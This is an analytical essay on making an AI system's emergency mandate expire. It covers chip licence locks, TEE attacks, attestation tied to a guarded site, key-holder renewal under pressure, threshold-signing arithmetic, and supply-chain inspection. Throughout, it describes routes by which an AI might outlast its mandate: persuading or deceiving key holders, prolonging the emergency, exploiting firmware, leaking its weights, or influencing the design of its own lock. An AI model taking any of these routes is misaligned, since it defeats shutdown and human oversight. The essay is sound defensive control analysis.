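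The fix is to keep server firmware and remote-management tools outside the mandate, on a network the system can't reach. For some related workstation processors, AMD likewise recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to stored firmware. People who don't take instructions from the system should also check the firmware before the mandate begins and after every repair.

### A limit that the maker's own software removed

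A restriction can fail without anyone attacking it. In 2021 and 2022, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards to make them less attractive to miners. It mistakenly removed part of the restriction in a driver release.

The assumption that the maker's updates would preserve the lock was wrong. A signature check can't catch a faulty release that the maker itself signed. A corrected driver restores the limit only on machines that install it, and an owner who prefers the faulty version has no reason to install the correction.

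An expiry mechanism that depends on drivers or firmware could fail in the same way. Petrie's firmware licence blocks a return to older versions, which helps once a machine has the fix but doesn't prevent the original mistake. The makers could require a second organisation to test and sign every release, and put the function that stops the chip into fixed circuits that no driver can switch off. During a six-week mandate, they could also refuse all updates except urgent security fixes. The AI should have no part in writing or approving any of this software.

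### Tying attestation to a guarded site

If a TEE is safe only where nobody can tamper with the server, the authoriser needs to know where the server is. Ordinary attestation doesn't include this information. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a simple way to add it:

1. When an organisation installs a server on its guarded site, it reads the processor's unique identifier from data that the chip maker has signed.
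2. The organisation signs a certificate that contains this identifier.
3. Whoever later checks the server's attestation also checks that its identifier matches the one in the certificate.
4. If the organisation sells the server or suspects tampering, it revokes the certificate.

An attestation key stolen from a machine elsewhere fails the third step, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, so the main expense is guarding the site.

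Sakurai, who works for a company in this field, compares the proposal with several alternatives. Rezabek and colleagues designed one of them, Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the TEE's attestation with a statement from a TPM, a separate security component that may be a chip or software.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | AMD processors only |
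| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company | The TPM takes 0.3 to 0.55 seconds per statement and may have flaws of its own |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Witnessing each machine is costly, and a majority must approve it |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs the machines | The verifier has to trust that organisation's physical security |

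The makers of an emergency system can apply the same idea directly, because they know which machines the mandate will use. They can record every processor's identifier at installation, and the authoriser and the holders of the weights' key can reject all others. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless.

Site-bound attestation doesn't protect against an attack on one of the listed machines. If someone used software to extract the root secret from a Milan processor at the guarded site, the forged attestations would carry the correct identifier even if they came from another country. Sakurai also excludes attacks by insiders at the site and tampering before delivery. A thief who had a server before the makers bought it might already have its keys. Sakurai suggests resetting the identity data at installation on processors that allow it, such as Intel's.

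### Guards, inspection and tamper response

Site-bound attestation is only as reliable as the site's physical security. The essay on permissionless TEEs describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. But it estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once someone has access, so a short unsupervised visit could be enough to carry it out.

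Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company won't attack its own machines because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That assumption is reasonable for a company that protects customers' data, but weaker for a mandate, because the staff might believe that the AI is the only thing ending a pandemic and tamper with a server at its request. The guards should report to the authoriser or another body outside the mandate, and no technician should work on a server alone.

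Inspecting servers after repairs would take the full-time work of three people during a six-week mandate on 16,000 chips. This assumes that each of the roughly 360 expected interruptions leads to a repair, and that two inspectors then spend an hour checking the server for added or altered parts, for a total of 720 person-hours. Inspectors could find foreign equipment this way, but they could not detect that someone had already copied a key.

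Tamper response is meant to wipe the key when sensors detect an intrusion, before a thief can read it. In a comment under Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs argues that protecting a whole system against physical threats would require the anti-tamper mechanisms of hardware security modules, which are small sealed devices for storing keys. FlexHEG would bring similar protection to AI chips. If the weights or their key pass through the server's main processor or memory, the enclosure would have to cover those too to stop attacks like TEE.fail.

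That would make repairs slower and more expensive. Technicians can replace a faulty memory module in an ordinary server within minutes, but in a sealed one they would have to remove the whole unit. A false alarm would also wipe the keys and stop a working server in the middle of the emergency. The makers would need spare sealed units and a procedure for giving them new keys, and the AI must not be able to start that procedure.

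### Do these failures count against every lock?

Schneier considers the physical attacks failures of the product, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many customers had relied on TEEs for this protection. Some blockchain networks let any machine in any location join if it presented a valid attestation.

The estimated cost of an attack fell from $170,000 to under $1,000, which also supports a pessimistic reading. The estimate in Vanish was wrong by a similar factor, so anyone who relies on a lock because it is expensive to defeat should expect errors of this size.

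Asad and colleagues, whose company works on confidential computing, reach the opposite conclusion. They write that the physical attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave such attacks outside the threat model. If they are right, TEE.fail is weak evidence about devices designed to withstand attacks by their owners, because it targeted processors whose makers never claimed the chips could resist it.

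This defence is fair for TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM, but not for Milan. AMD designed that processor to resist an attacker who controls the server's software, and to stop old firmware from passing as new. Its protection failed against such an attacker anyway, so a suitable threat model doesn't guarantee that the hardware is secure.

The failures therefore count most heavily against expiry mechanisms that need a complex commercial processor to keep a secret, including any design that decrypts weights inside a TEE or trusts a chip's attestation without further checks. They count much less against a lock made of fixed circuits that holds only a public key, because it has no secret to extract and very little software to exploit.

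But nobody has built the simpler lock, so it has no record of surviving attacks either. Shen and Qin reported their attack more than four years after AMD published its first fix for Milan's firmware, so a flaw can stay hidden through years of commercial use. Makers who commission a new lock for an emergency won't have years to wait for flaws to surface. They could give early samples and full design documents to independent researchers, offer a large reward for any break, and postpone the mandate if the researchers succeed.

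## Can the key holders refuse to renew?

Even a lock that nobody can break will accept a correctly signed licence. If the authoriser is able to renew a mandate, the mandate ends only when people let it end, and they may fail to do so even if nobody has stolen a signing key. Four kinds of pressure could lead them to renew when they shouldn't:

- Persuasion changes a key holder's opinion about whether the mandate should continue.
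- Deception makes a holder apply the right rule to false facts.
- Threats make a holder afraid to refuse.
- Dependence makes refusal costly, because services that people need would stop at the lapse.

### When refusing costs too much

Dependence requires no ill intent from anyone, including the AI. Take a holder who only wants the best outcome for the public. Let *L* be the harm that the lapse would do, *H* the harm if an untrustworthy system keeps its powers, and *q* the holder's estimate of the chance that the system is untrustworthy. The holder should refuse if

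*q* × *H* > *L*, or *q* > *L*/*H*.

If *L* is a hundredth of *H*, the holder should refuse whenever *q* is above 1%. But if hospitals and power companies come to rely on the system so heavily that *L* rises to a fifth of *H*, the holder should refuse only if *q* is above 20%. An honest, well-informed holder could therefore renew a mandate in its second year despite evidence that would have led them to refuse in the first month.

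The organisation that looks after the internet's naming system faced a similar choice in 2020. The domain name system (DNS) turns the names of websites into numerical addresses. ICANN, which coordinates it, holds a master key whose signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. It renews the signatures about every three months, at a ceremony that normally requires outside key holders as well as staff. When the pandemic stopped people from travelling, ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that failing to sign would ultimately mean "a widespread catastrophic failure of the DNS". It ranked four options:

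1. Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three outside holders.
2. Hold it with the three outside holders who lived in the United States.
3. Hold it with staff near Los Angeles, without the required outside holders in the room.
4. Stop signing.

Before it could safely stop signing, ICANN would have had to get network operators worldwide to switch off their signature checks at short notice, which carried a high risk of outages. It revised its rules to permit the other options and chose a version of the third. According to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, only seven people would be in the facility, the outside holders would take part remotely, and staff would look after the security items those holders normally keep. The ceremony would also produce nine months of signatures instead of three.

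This was a sensible way to keep the internet working, and ICANN livestreamed it. ICANN made the changes in good faith, because it had no tolerable way to stop. But an AI trying to outlast its mandate would want much the same changes: fewer outsiders in the room, the outsiders' keys held by the operator's staff, and licences three times as long.

Makers of an emergency system should therefore prepare for the lapse before they grant the mandate. They could require a replacement, run by people or simpler software, for every service the system takes over. They could also regularly switch the system off for a day and record what stops working. If the list of failures grows between tests, *L* is rising, and the key holders should know that before they decide anything else.

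The baseline rules that Petrie and colleagues propose could also make a lapse less harmful. Besides allowing work on small clusters, these rules could permit specific programs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards. A hospital could then keep using an approved scheduling program after the mandate ended. Petrie and colleagues warn that such approvals are risky if nobody can revoke them, because a model's dangers may become known long after its release.

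The renewal rules should also treat a missing quorum as a refusal. ICANN needed a way to sign without its outside key holders, but a mandate should have no emergency procedure that lets the operator's staff sign for absent key holders.

### What experiments on persuasion show

AI systems can already change people's opinions more effectively than skilled humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political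 topic.

The randomly chosen members of the public could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals themselves. Effects are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, compared with control | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|---|
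| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The AI's advantage in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, while those in the other rows come from pooled data.) In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence.

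In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers questioned the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Why key holders may respond differently

These results do not measure how likely a trained official is to sign an improper renewal. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, no rule about what counted as a good enough reason, and at most a pound at risk. A key holder would have colleagues, written criteria, time to check claims, and responsibility for the outcome. A 13-point shift in opinion also does not mean a 13% chance that a key holder would sign.

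One result looks closer to a decision, though participants faced no consequences for changing their minds about a policy in a survey. Among participants who first opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones, so knowledge of the issue gave only modest protection. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people who had to follow a fixed rule, so the experiments don't show that a rule would protect a key holder either.

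There are also reasons to expect a stronger effect during a mandate. The participants had short conversations with a stranger, whereas an emergency system might deal with the holders' advisers every day for months. The system might also be more persuasive than the models in the experiments, because developers have since replaced even the newest of them.

The researchers also tested a slower version of the AI, which was limited to about 55 words a message and had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply, roughly as long as the debaters took. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Holders should therefore receive renewal requests as short documents in a fixed format, without any conversation. But coached debaters working at that speed still moved opinions by almost 10 points, so a limit on length is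 not enough. It would be safer to forbid all contact between the system and the holders, and to have people outside the mandate present the cases for and against renewal.

A waiting period between the presentation and the vote might also help, since the effects faded. But the follow-up came after at least five months, so it does not show whether a delay of a few days would help.

### Deciding on facts the system cannot supply

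A key holder who can't be talked out of a rule can still apply it to false information. Participants in the experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Careful reading is therefore a weak defence, and holders need information from a source that the AI can't alter. In a pandemic, the renewal rule could depend on admissions at a sample of hospitals, counted by staff who take no instructions from the AI and delivered to the holders on paper. The holders should refuse to renew if the figures don't arrive.

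Independent figures do not help if the system can influence the danger itself. A system that loses its powers when an outbreak ends has a reason not to end it completely, and accurate case counts would then keep supporting renewal. The makers can limit this risk by setting in advance a maximum number of renewals that applies regardless of the figures.

### What a threshold scheme adds

A threshold scheme protects against the failure of a few holders. Suppose that there are nine, that five must sign, and that an improper request sways each of them with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *j* of them sign is

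C(9, *j*) × 0.2^*j* × 0.8^(9 − *j*),

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from nine. Adding the results for five, six and seven signatures (eight and nine contribute almost nothing) gives

0.0165 + 0.0028 + 0.0003 = 0.0196, or about 2%.

A single holder would give in 20% of the time. But the protection weakens if people can keep asking. Over 24 independent monthly requests, the chance that at least one succeeds is

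1 − (1 − 0.0196)^24 ≈ 38%.

The scheme also depends heavily on how easily each holder is swayed. If a request has a 0.5 probability of swaying each holder, it succeeds half the time, so nine holders are no better than one. If the probability is 0.8, the request succeeds 98% of the time, so a single holder would be safer.

The figure of 38% applies only if someone can repeat a request after a refusal. If no one can, a system whose chips stop at the first refusal would have to win every month. The makers should therefore make the first refusal final, for example by having the holders destroy their shares of the signing key. They should also fix terms such as the number of chips and the length of licences at the start, because requests to change them while the mandate is properly running would give the system repeated chances. In practice the requests would not be independent. A holder who has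 accepted a false argument once will probably accept it again, so a system that wins one improper renewal may win many.

Raising the threshold makes improper renewals rarer but accidental lapses more common. The table again assumes that each holder is swayed with probability 0.2, except in the last column, which assumes that the renewals are proper but each holder is unavailable 5% of the time.

| Signatures needed | One improper request succeeds | At least one of 24 improper requests succeeds | Accidental lapse during 24 proper renewals |
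|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 38% | 0.08% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 18% |

Requiring seven signatures would be a good choice if the makers could reduce accidental lapses, for instance by giving holders a week to sign instead of a day.

### Shared advisers

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If all nine read the same report and follow it, and the report is misleading with probability 0.2, an improper request succeeds 20% of the time. Over 24 such requests, the chance of at least one success is above 99%.

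Separate advisers restore some of the protection. With three teams of advisers, each briefing three holders who follow its advice, five signatures require at least two misled teams. The chance of that is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

If seven signatures are required, all three teams must be misled, and the chance falls to 0.8%. The makers should therefore set the threshold by counting independent sources of advice as well as people.

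Holders may share an employer, a government, a news source or the software that summarises their documents. If they all use assistants built on the same AI model, one error in that model could mislead them all. Before the mandate begins, the makers could list these connections for each holder and check that no single connection is shared by enough holders to approve a renewal.

The holders for the internet's master key are diverse by this standard. IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key, lists 14 officers from 13 countries in *Trusted Community Representatives* and excludes anyone directly affiliated with the organisations that run the system. But both sites where the officers meet are in the United States. One of the officers, writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), points out that government action could stop holders from any country doing their job.

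### Threats and haste

A threshold scheme also makes intimidation harder, because someone would have to frighten five people instead of one. Harming holders or keeping them away would not help the system, since the mandate lapses if too few remain to sign. This protection fails if the operator is allowed to appoint replacements quickly. Only a body outside the mandate should be able to appoint them, and it should act too slowly for several holders to be replaced before the next renewal.

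IANA publishes the names of its key holders, which makes sense for a system that depends on public trust. If the makers of a mandate did the same, the AI and its supporters would know whom to pressure. The makers could instead publish the rules and the result of each vote but keep the names secret until the mandate ends. Secrecy makes the holders less accountable, though, and a system with broad access to data might identify them anyway. The holders could also use one of the threshold schemes whose signatures do not reveal who took part, so that nobody could prove from the signature who refused.

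Time pressure can have a similar effect to a threat. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) calls for major changes to American launch procedures, partly to stop a president from being rushed into decisions about retaliation. A mandate's makers have the advantage of knowing every renewal date in advance, so they can open each decision a fixed number of days before the licence runs out and forbid anyone to shorten that period, even in an emergency.

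### What root keys and nuclear locks protect against

The ceremonies for the internet's master key show that a group of volunteers can manage a valuable secret for many years. According to a presentation by the Czech officer Ondřej Filip, each site has seven officers and at least three attend a ceremony, so five would have to stay away to prevent one under the normal rules. The arrangement makes it hard to misuse the key secretly, and ICANN says it spreads the roles out to reduce the risk of collusion.

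But it does not test whether people can refuse a renewal that others want. The officers check seals, serial numbers and procedures. They don't decide whether the internet should keep getting its signatures, because the answer is almost always yes. They also have no true veto, because ICANN designed the sites so that staff could run a ceremony alone after a disaster. For a mandate, the holders' shares should be mathematically necessary to sign a licence, and the operator should have no copies of them.

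The ceremonies can also tolerate more delay than a mandate might. APNIC describes a failed safe lock that caused a two-day delay. The same fault would end a mandate that ran on daily licences.

The locks on nuclear weapons guard against a different failure, unauthorised use. A permissive action link keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American controls concentrate on preventing use before the president has given permission. They protect against thieves and disobedient officers, but not against a bad decision by the president. The Congressional Research Service notes that military leaders may seek to adjust a president's order so that it complies with the laws of armed conflict, but otherwise finds no legal barrier to ordering a first strike.

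The president could also give a valid order based on false information. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* treats first use based on mistaken information as a risk that reforms should reduce, and suggests that a miscalculated launch is arguably more likely today than a massive attack by another nuclear power. Key holders could likewise be deceived into signing a licence. Protecting the signing key better wouldn't prevent this, because the holders would be using it exactly as the rules allow.

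### A deadline that nobody can extend

The makers could remove the decision about whether to renew. A chip based on Petrie's design could have room to record only a fixed number of licences, or the key holders could destroy the signing key after issuing the last one. Persuading, deceiving or threatening the holders would then not get those chips another licence. People would still come to depend on the system, but they would have a firm date by which to replace it.

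A date that people can move may slip for ordinary reasons. ICANN planned to replace its master key every three years, but after the replacement in 2018, it scheduled the next one for 11 October 2026. It attributes the delay to the pandemic and an upgrade of the devices that store the key, among other things.

The cost of a fixed deadline is that the danger may not have passed. Let *d* be the chance that the system is still needed on that date, and *C* the harm if it stops anyway. Let *r* be the chance of an improper renewal under a deadline that people can extend, and *H* the harm if that happens. The fixed deadline is better if

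*r* × *H* > *d* × *C*.

If *d* is 10% and *r* is 2%, the fixed deadline is better only if *H* is more than five times *C*. If *r* is instead 38%, the fixed deadline is better even if *H* is only about 0.27 times *C*. These comparisons assume that key holders always renew when they should, an assumption that favours the extendable deadline. People who think a system might keep its power permanently will put *H* far above *C*, so a fixed date will appeal to them even if *r* is small. If the emergency threatens as many lives as a rogue system would, the choice depends on *r*, which nobody has measured.

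The lapse itself can also do harm. A laboratory might lose a batch of vaccine halfway through production. If the system is defending networks against other AI systems, attackers who know the date can wait for it. Keeping the date secret would not solve this, because the people who rely on the system need to know when to replace it.

A gradual reduction would avoid some of this harm. For example, the makers could give half of the chips enough recording space for six weeks of licences, a quarter enough for 12 weeks, an eighth enough for 18 weeks, and so on. A mandate that began with 16,000 chips would have 8,000 after six weeks and about 16 after 60 weeks, roughly the number that one copy of a trillion-parameter model needs. Key holders could end the mandate sooner but could not slow the decline. Even one copy can issue orders, so the system's credentials would also have to shrink on a similar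 schedule.

A fixed deadline applies only to the chips that contain it. If the danger continues, the makers can grant a new mandate on new chips, and the people who approve it will face the same four pressures. Petrie and colleagues see little guarantee that those who set a chip's rules would limit their own ability to change them later. A new mandate at least requires new hardware and a new review, which gives opponents time to object.

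The makers also have to choose when to hold that review. If they hold it before the lapse, the old system can still influence the result. If they wait until afterwards, people will be without protection while the makers decide. Keeping a second set of locked chips ready, with no licences issued for them, would shorten that gap, but it would also make a new mandate easier to approve.

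## Which combination of safeguards would hold?

Fixing the number of renewals closes one route past a deadline and leaves the others open. Engineers use a failure tree to see how such routes combine. In a simple tree for an expiry mechanism, the system keeps its power if any of these things happens:

- A copy of the weights leaves the site and finds suitable unlocked hardware.
- The lock on the original chips fails.
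- The key holders grant a renewal that they should have refused.

Let *a* be the chance that the weights leave, *b* the chance that a copy then finds hardware, *c* the chance that the lock fails, and *d* the chance of an improper renewal. If the routes are independent, the chance that the deadline fails is

1 − (1 − *ab*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

Nobody has measured these chances. Purely for illustration, let *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.2. The deadline then fails with probability

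1 − 0.73 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 45%.

A perfect lock would lower this only to 1 − 0.73 × 0.8, or about 42%. The table shows what other changes would do.

| Change | Chance that the deadline fails |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Perfect lock | 42% |
| No renewal possible | 31% |
| Chance of a leak cut from 30% to 3% | 26% |
| No renewal possible, and 3% chance of a leak | 8% |
| All of these changes | 3% |

With these numbers, the makers would do better to improve the lock last, after dealing with leaks and renewals, because the lock then accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining risk.

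The tree omits some routes, such as a successor system or staff who keep following old orders. One more independent route with a 10% chance of success would raise the total from 45% to 50%.

### When one cause opens several routes

The safeguards probably would not fail independently, because the same ability could help an AI get around each of them. A very persuasive system might win over a technician, the owner of a data centre and a majority of the key holders. A system good at finding software flaws would threaten the lock's firmware, the servers that hold the weights and the computers on which the key holders sign.

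Suppose the makers think their system is equally likely to be too weak to use any of the routes or strong enough to double *a*, *c* and *d*. The averages are the same as before, but the overall chance of failure falls to 38%, because the failures now tend to happen together. If the system is strong, however, the deadline fails 75% of the time. The makers need the deadline mainly for a strong system, so they should plan for 75%.

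Shared causes also make the individual estimates less reliable. A 5% chance that the lock fails may hold only if thousands of security blocks don't fail together, and a 20% chance of an improper renewal only if advisers don't make the same mistake. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. The paper is about methods of training AI systems to behave safely, but the arithmetic applies equally to locks and guards.

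A single accident can also make several safeguards fail. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes a bomb that had four safety mechanisms and fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one mechanism, and the break-up disabled two more.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, recommends treating failures with a common cause separately from independent ones. Developers list the possible common causes and show that each is unlikely. For an expiry date, developers could take each cause, such as a persuasive system, a corrupt site manager or a flaw in widely used software, and mark every safeguard it would disable. If one cause would disable every safeguard on a route past the expiry date, developers should count those safeguards as one.

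Safeguards that use AI systems to check other AI systems may fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models, which found that their errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If makers used AI to monitor outgoing data, review the lock's code and brief the key holders, the same error might defeat all three safeguards.

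Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a safeguard that fails under different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions. By that reasoning, a network link that physically can't carry much data may add more protection than a second software monitor, even if the monitor performs better in tests. An AI couldn't increase the link's capacity through persuasion, although it might persuade someone to replace the link.

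### Four designs and the assumptions they leave

The simplest design is shutdown by the operator, the company that runs the machines, on the agreed date. A second option is to put firmware licences on existing chips. In a third, the makers build licences into new chips and keep those chips at a guarded site with an egress cap. A fourth is to put the system on a machine with no network connection and destroy it on a fixed date. The table shows what has to be true for each design to work.

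| Assumption | Operator shutdown | Firmware licences | Embedded licences, guarded site, egress cap | Isolated machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay put | No copy has left | No copy has left | The cap and the guards hold throughout | Nobody carries out a drive, and the site has no overlooked channel |
| No unlocked hardware is available | Needed if a copy has left | Needed if a copy has left | Needed if a copy has left | Needed if a copy has left |
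| The mechanism can tell the time | The operator keeps to the date | The authoriser keeps to the date | The authoriser keeps to the date, or the chips limit the number of licences | The people who destroy it keep to the date |
| The hardware resists attack | The system can't control the power supply | The single check has no flaw | The blocks have no flaw in common | The isolation holds |
| People can refuse | The operator stops a system that others still want | The key holders refuse | The key holders refuse, unless the chips limit the number of licences | Staff destroy a machine that others still want |

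Operator shutdown is the only one of these designs that any data centre could use today. Flaws in a chip's firmware also can't stop a person from opening a circuit breaker. But like any stop signal, operator shutdown depends on somebody acting. The makers can reduce this weakness by giving control of the breaker to a body that is outside the mandate and gains nothing from an extension.

Firmware licences make stopping the default, but the makers have to decide whether an expired licence slows a chip or stops it completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip whose licence has run out falls back to 1% of its performance. That would suit an export rule, but a system with 16,000 chips would keep as much computing power as 160 unrestricted chips, enough to run ten copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 chips each. A lock for an emergency system should therefore stop the chips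 completely.

Embedded licences depend on fewer assumptions, especially if each chip can record only a fixed number of licences. But this is the only one of the four designs that the makers could not start building from existing parts.

An isolated machine is the hardest to escape from over a network, but someone still has to decide to destroy it, just as an operator has to decide to shut a system down. Limiting its fuel would make it stop by default. Sixteen chips and their cooling draw about 21 kW, so six weeks of operation takes about 21,000 kWh. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.5 kWh per litre, so with no grid connection, a 6,000-litre tank would run out around the expiry date. The fuel would last longer if the machine used less power, so staff would still have to destroy it and every drive it had used.

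### Why a more useful system is harder to confine

How closely the makers can confine a system depends on what they need from it. Suppose an isolated machine tells doctors whether each of 1,000 candidate drugs a day is worth testing, and may answer only yes or no. Its answers carry 1,000 bits a day. A 1 TB model has 8 trillion bits, so sending it out this way would take about 22 million years. But the machine could leak a 256-bit key in 256 answers, so it should never hold the key to an encrypted backup of itself. The doctors can also test its advice in a laboratory before they rely on it.

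A system that stabilises the world, for example by defending networks everywhere against hostile AI systems, can't work like this. It has to receive data from thousands of sites, respond within seconds and give instructions that nobody has time to check. Its wider channels raise *a* in the failure tree, and its additional dependants raise *d*. Unlike a pandemic response, its task may also have no natural end, because a world that needs an AI to keep it stable the day before the lapse will probably still need one the day after.

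Let *B* be the harm that ending the emergency would prevent, and *H* the harm if the system keeps its powers. Suppose a widely connected system would end the emergency with probability 0.8 and outlast its mandate with probability 0.45, while a closely confined one would do so with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05. The widely connected system is the better choice if

(0.8 − 0.3) × *B* > (0.45 − 0.05) × *H*, or *B* > 0.8 × *H*.

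On these invented numbers, the wide mandate is justified only if the emergency is nearly as bad as a permanent loss of control, and many emergencies would not be that bad.

The makers could also have a confined system write plans for people or weaker AI systems to carry out. People would then depend on the plans, which they would still have after the lapse. This is slower, and it would fail against an enemy that changes tactics by the minute. It suits emergencies in which the hard part is knowing what to do, such as designing a vaccine. Reviewers would still need to check the plans for anything meant to restore the system later.

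### The lock has to come before the system

Every design above assumes that the system had no influence over the safeguards. This is easiest to arrange if people design, make and check the lock before the system exists, but chip designers already rely heavily on AI. OpenAI says that its own models helped take its Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out, when a design goes to the factory, in nine months. It says AI also sped up verification and helped optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits.

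Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that the AI tools improved on human designs for some of these circuits, by 56% for one type of multiplier. People remained responsible for Jalapeño's architecture. The company Architect Labs says it has gone further with a chip named Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and AI generated and verified the logic and wrote the firmware in under two weeks. Nobody has manufactured Redwood, which so far runs only on a reprogrammable chip.

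These examples matter for a deadline because Petrie proposes giving security blocks simple jobs such as addition, so an AI tool that optimises arithmetic circuits could end up redesigning part of the lock. Even without bad intentions, a tool rewarded for saving space might remove thousands of near-identical checks as redundant. The makers should exclude the blocks from automatic optimisation and confirm afterwards that the finished layout still contains all of them.

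Even if the system with the mandate never worked on the lock, an earlier model from the same developer might have, and it might have overlooked the same flaws that its successor later finds. The makers should record which models helped with which parts, and keep any model related to the future system away from the lock.

AI help is much less of a problem where an independent tool can check the result. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), the AI agents now on sale submit their proposals to older, deterministic programs that accept or reject them. These programs don't check whether the specification itself is right, so people should write the lock's specification and decide which properties the tools must check. If no such tool checks an AI's code review, the makers should use the review to find mistakes but never as proof that none are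 left.

A suitable order of work would be:

1. People write the lock's specification and publish it for criticism.
2. Engineers design the security blocks without help from any model related to the future system.
3. Outside teams, using AI from other developers, try to break the design.
4. A factory makes the chips, and independent laboratories inspect a random sample.
5. Guards store the chips until the mandate begins.
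6. Only then do the makers load the system onto them.

This order conflicts with the advice to keep up with improving attackers by using the newest possible lock. Engineers could reconcile the two by designing a security block once and placing it, unchanged, in each new generation of chips. Petrie notes that chip designers routinely build in ready-made blocks from other companies. A block of about 40,000 transistors is small enough to study in detail. The makers would still have to audit the layout of each new chip, and retire the block if anyone found a flaw.

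### Inspecting finished chips

A sound chip design offers no protection if the factory makes a different chip. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by compromising the supply chain than by attacking individual chips, because a single alteration can affect a whole production run. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for their guarantee processor monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists three partial remedies: encrypting the design before it goes to the factory, imaging the chip afterwards, and keeping a public record of each stage of production.

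Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of the chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest the same for a guarantee processor with a published design, so that outsiders can compare the images with the design. This works better when more chips have been altered. If every chip has been altered, inspecting one may be enough. If 160 of 16,000 have been altered, inspectors need to image about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 16 have been altered, which is enough for one copy of the system, inspectors need to image about 2,700, usually destroying them.

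Inspectors can also examine an altered part of a chip without noticing the alteration. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing technology. In every generation, some standard building blocks with different functions looked the same, and the problem was worst in the newest. Sharper images of the same kind might not help, because the similarity comes mostly from the building blocks themselves rather than from the image quality. The newest chips in the study used 28-nanometre technology, which is much coarser than that of current AI chips, so the results may understate the problem.

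Designers can fix this by identifying the building blocks that look alike and avoiding them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have very little effect on the chip's size or speed. But they assume that the design contained no deliberate flaws when it left the designers. Imaging checks whether a chip matches its design, so it would not catch a flaw that an AI had put into the design itself.

Before the mandate, the makers can also test every chip without destroying any, by letting the licences run out and checking that each chip stops. This would expose a missing lock, but not an alteration that stays dormant until some later condition is met. They should then keep the chips under guard. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a chip registry and logs of when each chip was on or off, so that inspectors can ask about unexplained gaps.

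The tests are still some way from routine use. Ansari cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level of assurance includes destructive testing of hardware samples. The framework's creators do not yet consider that level technically and organisationally feasible.

### Independent designs

The makers could fit two locks designed by separate teams, so that the system could run past its expiry date only if both failed. If each lock had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both failed would be 0.25% if the failures were independent, and up to 5% if they shared a cause. An accidental fault in either lock could also stop the system early, so the makers would need spare chips.

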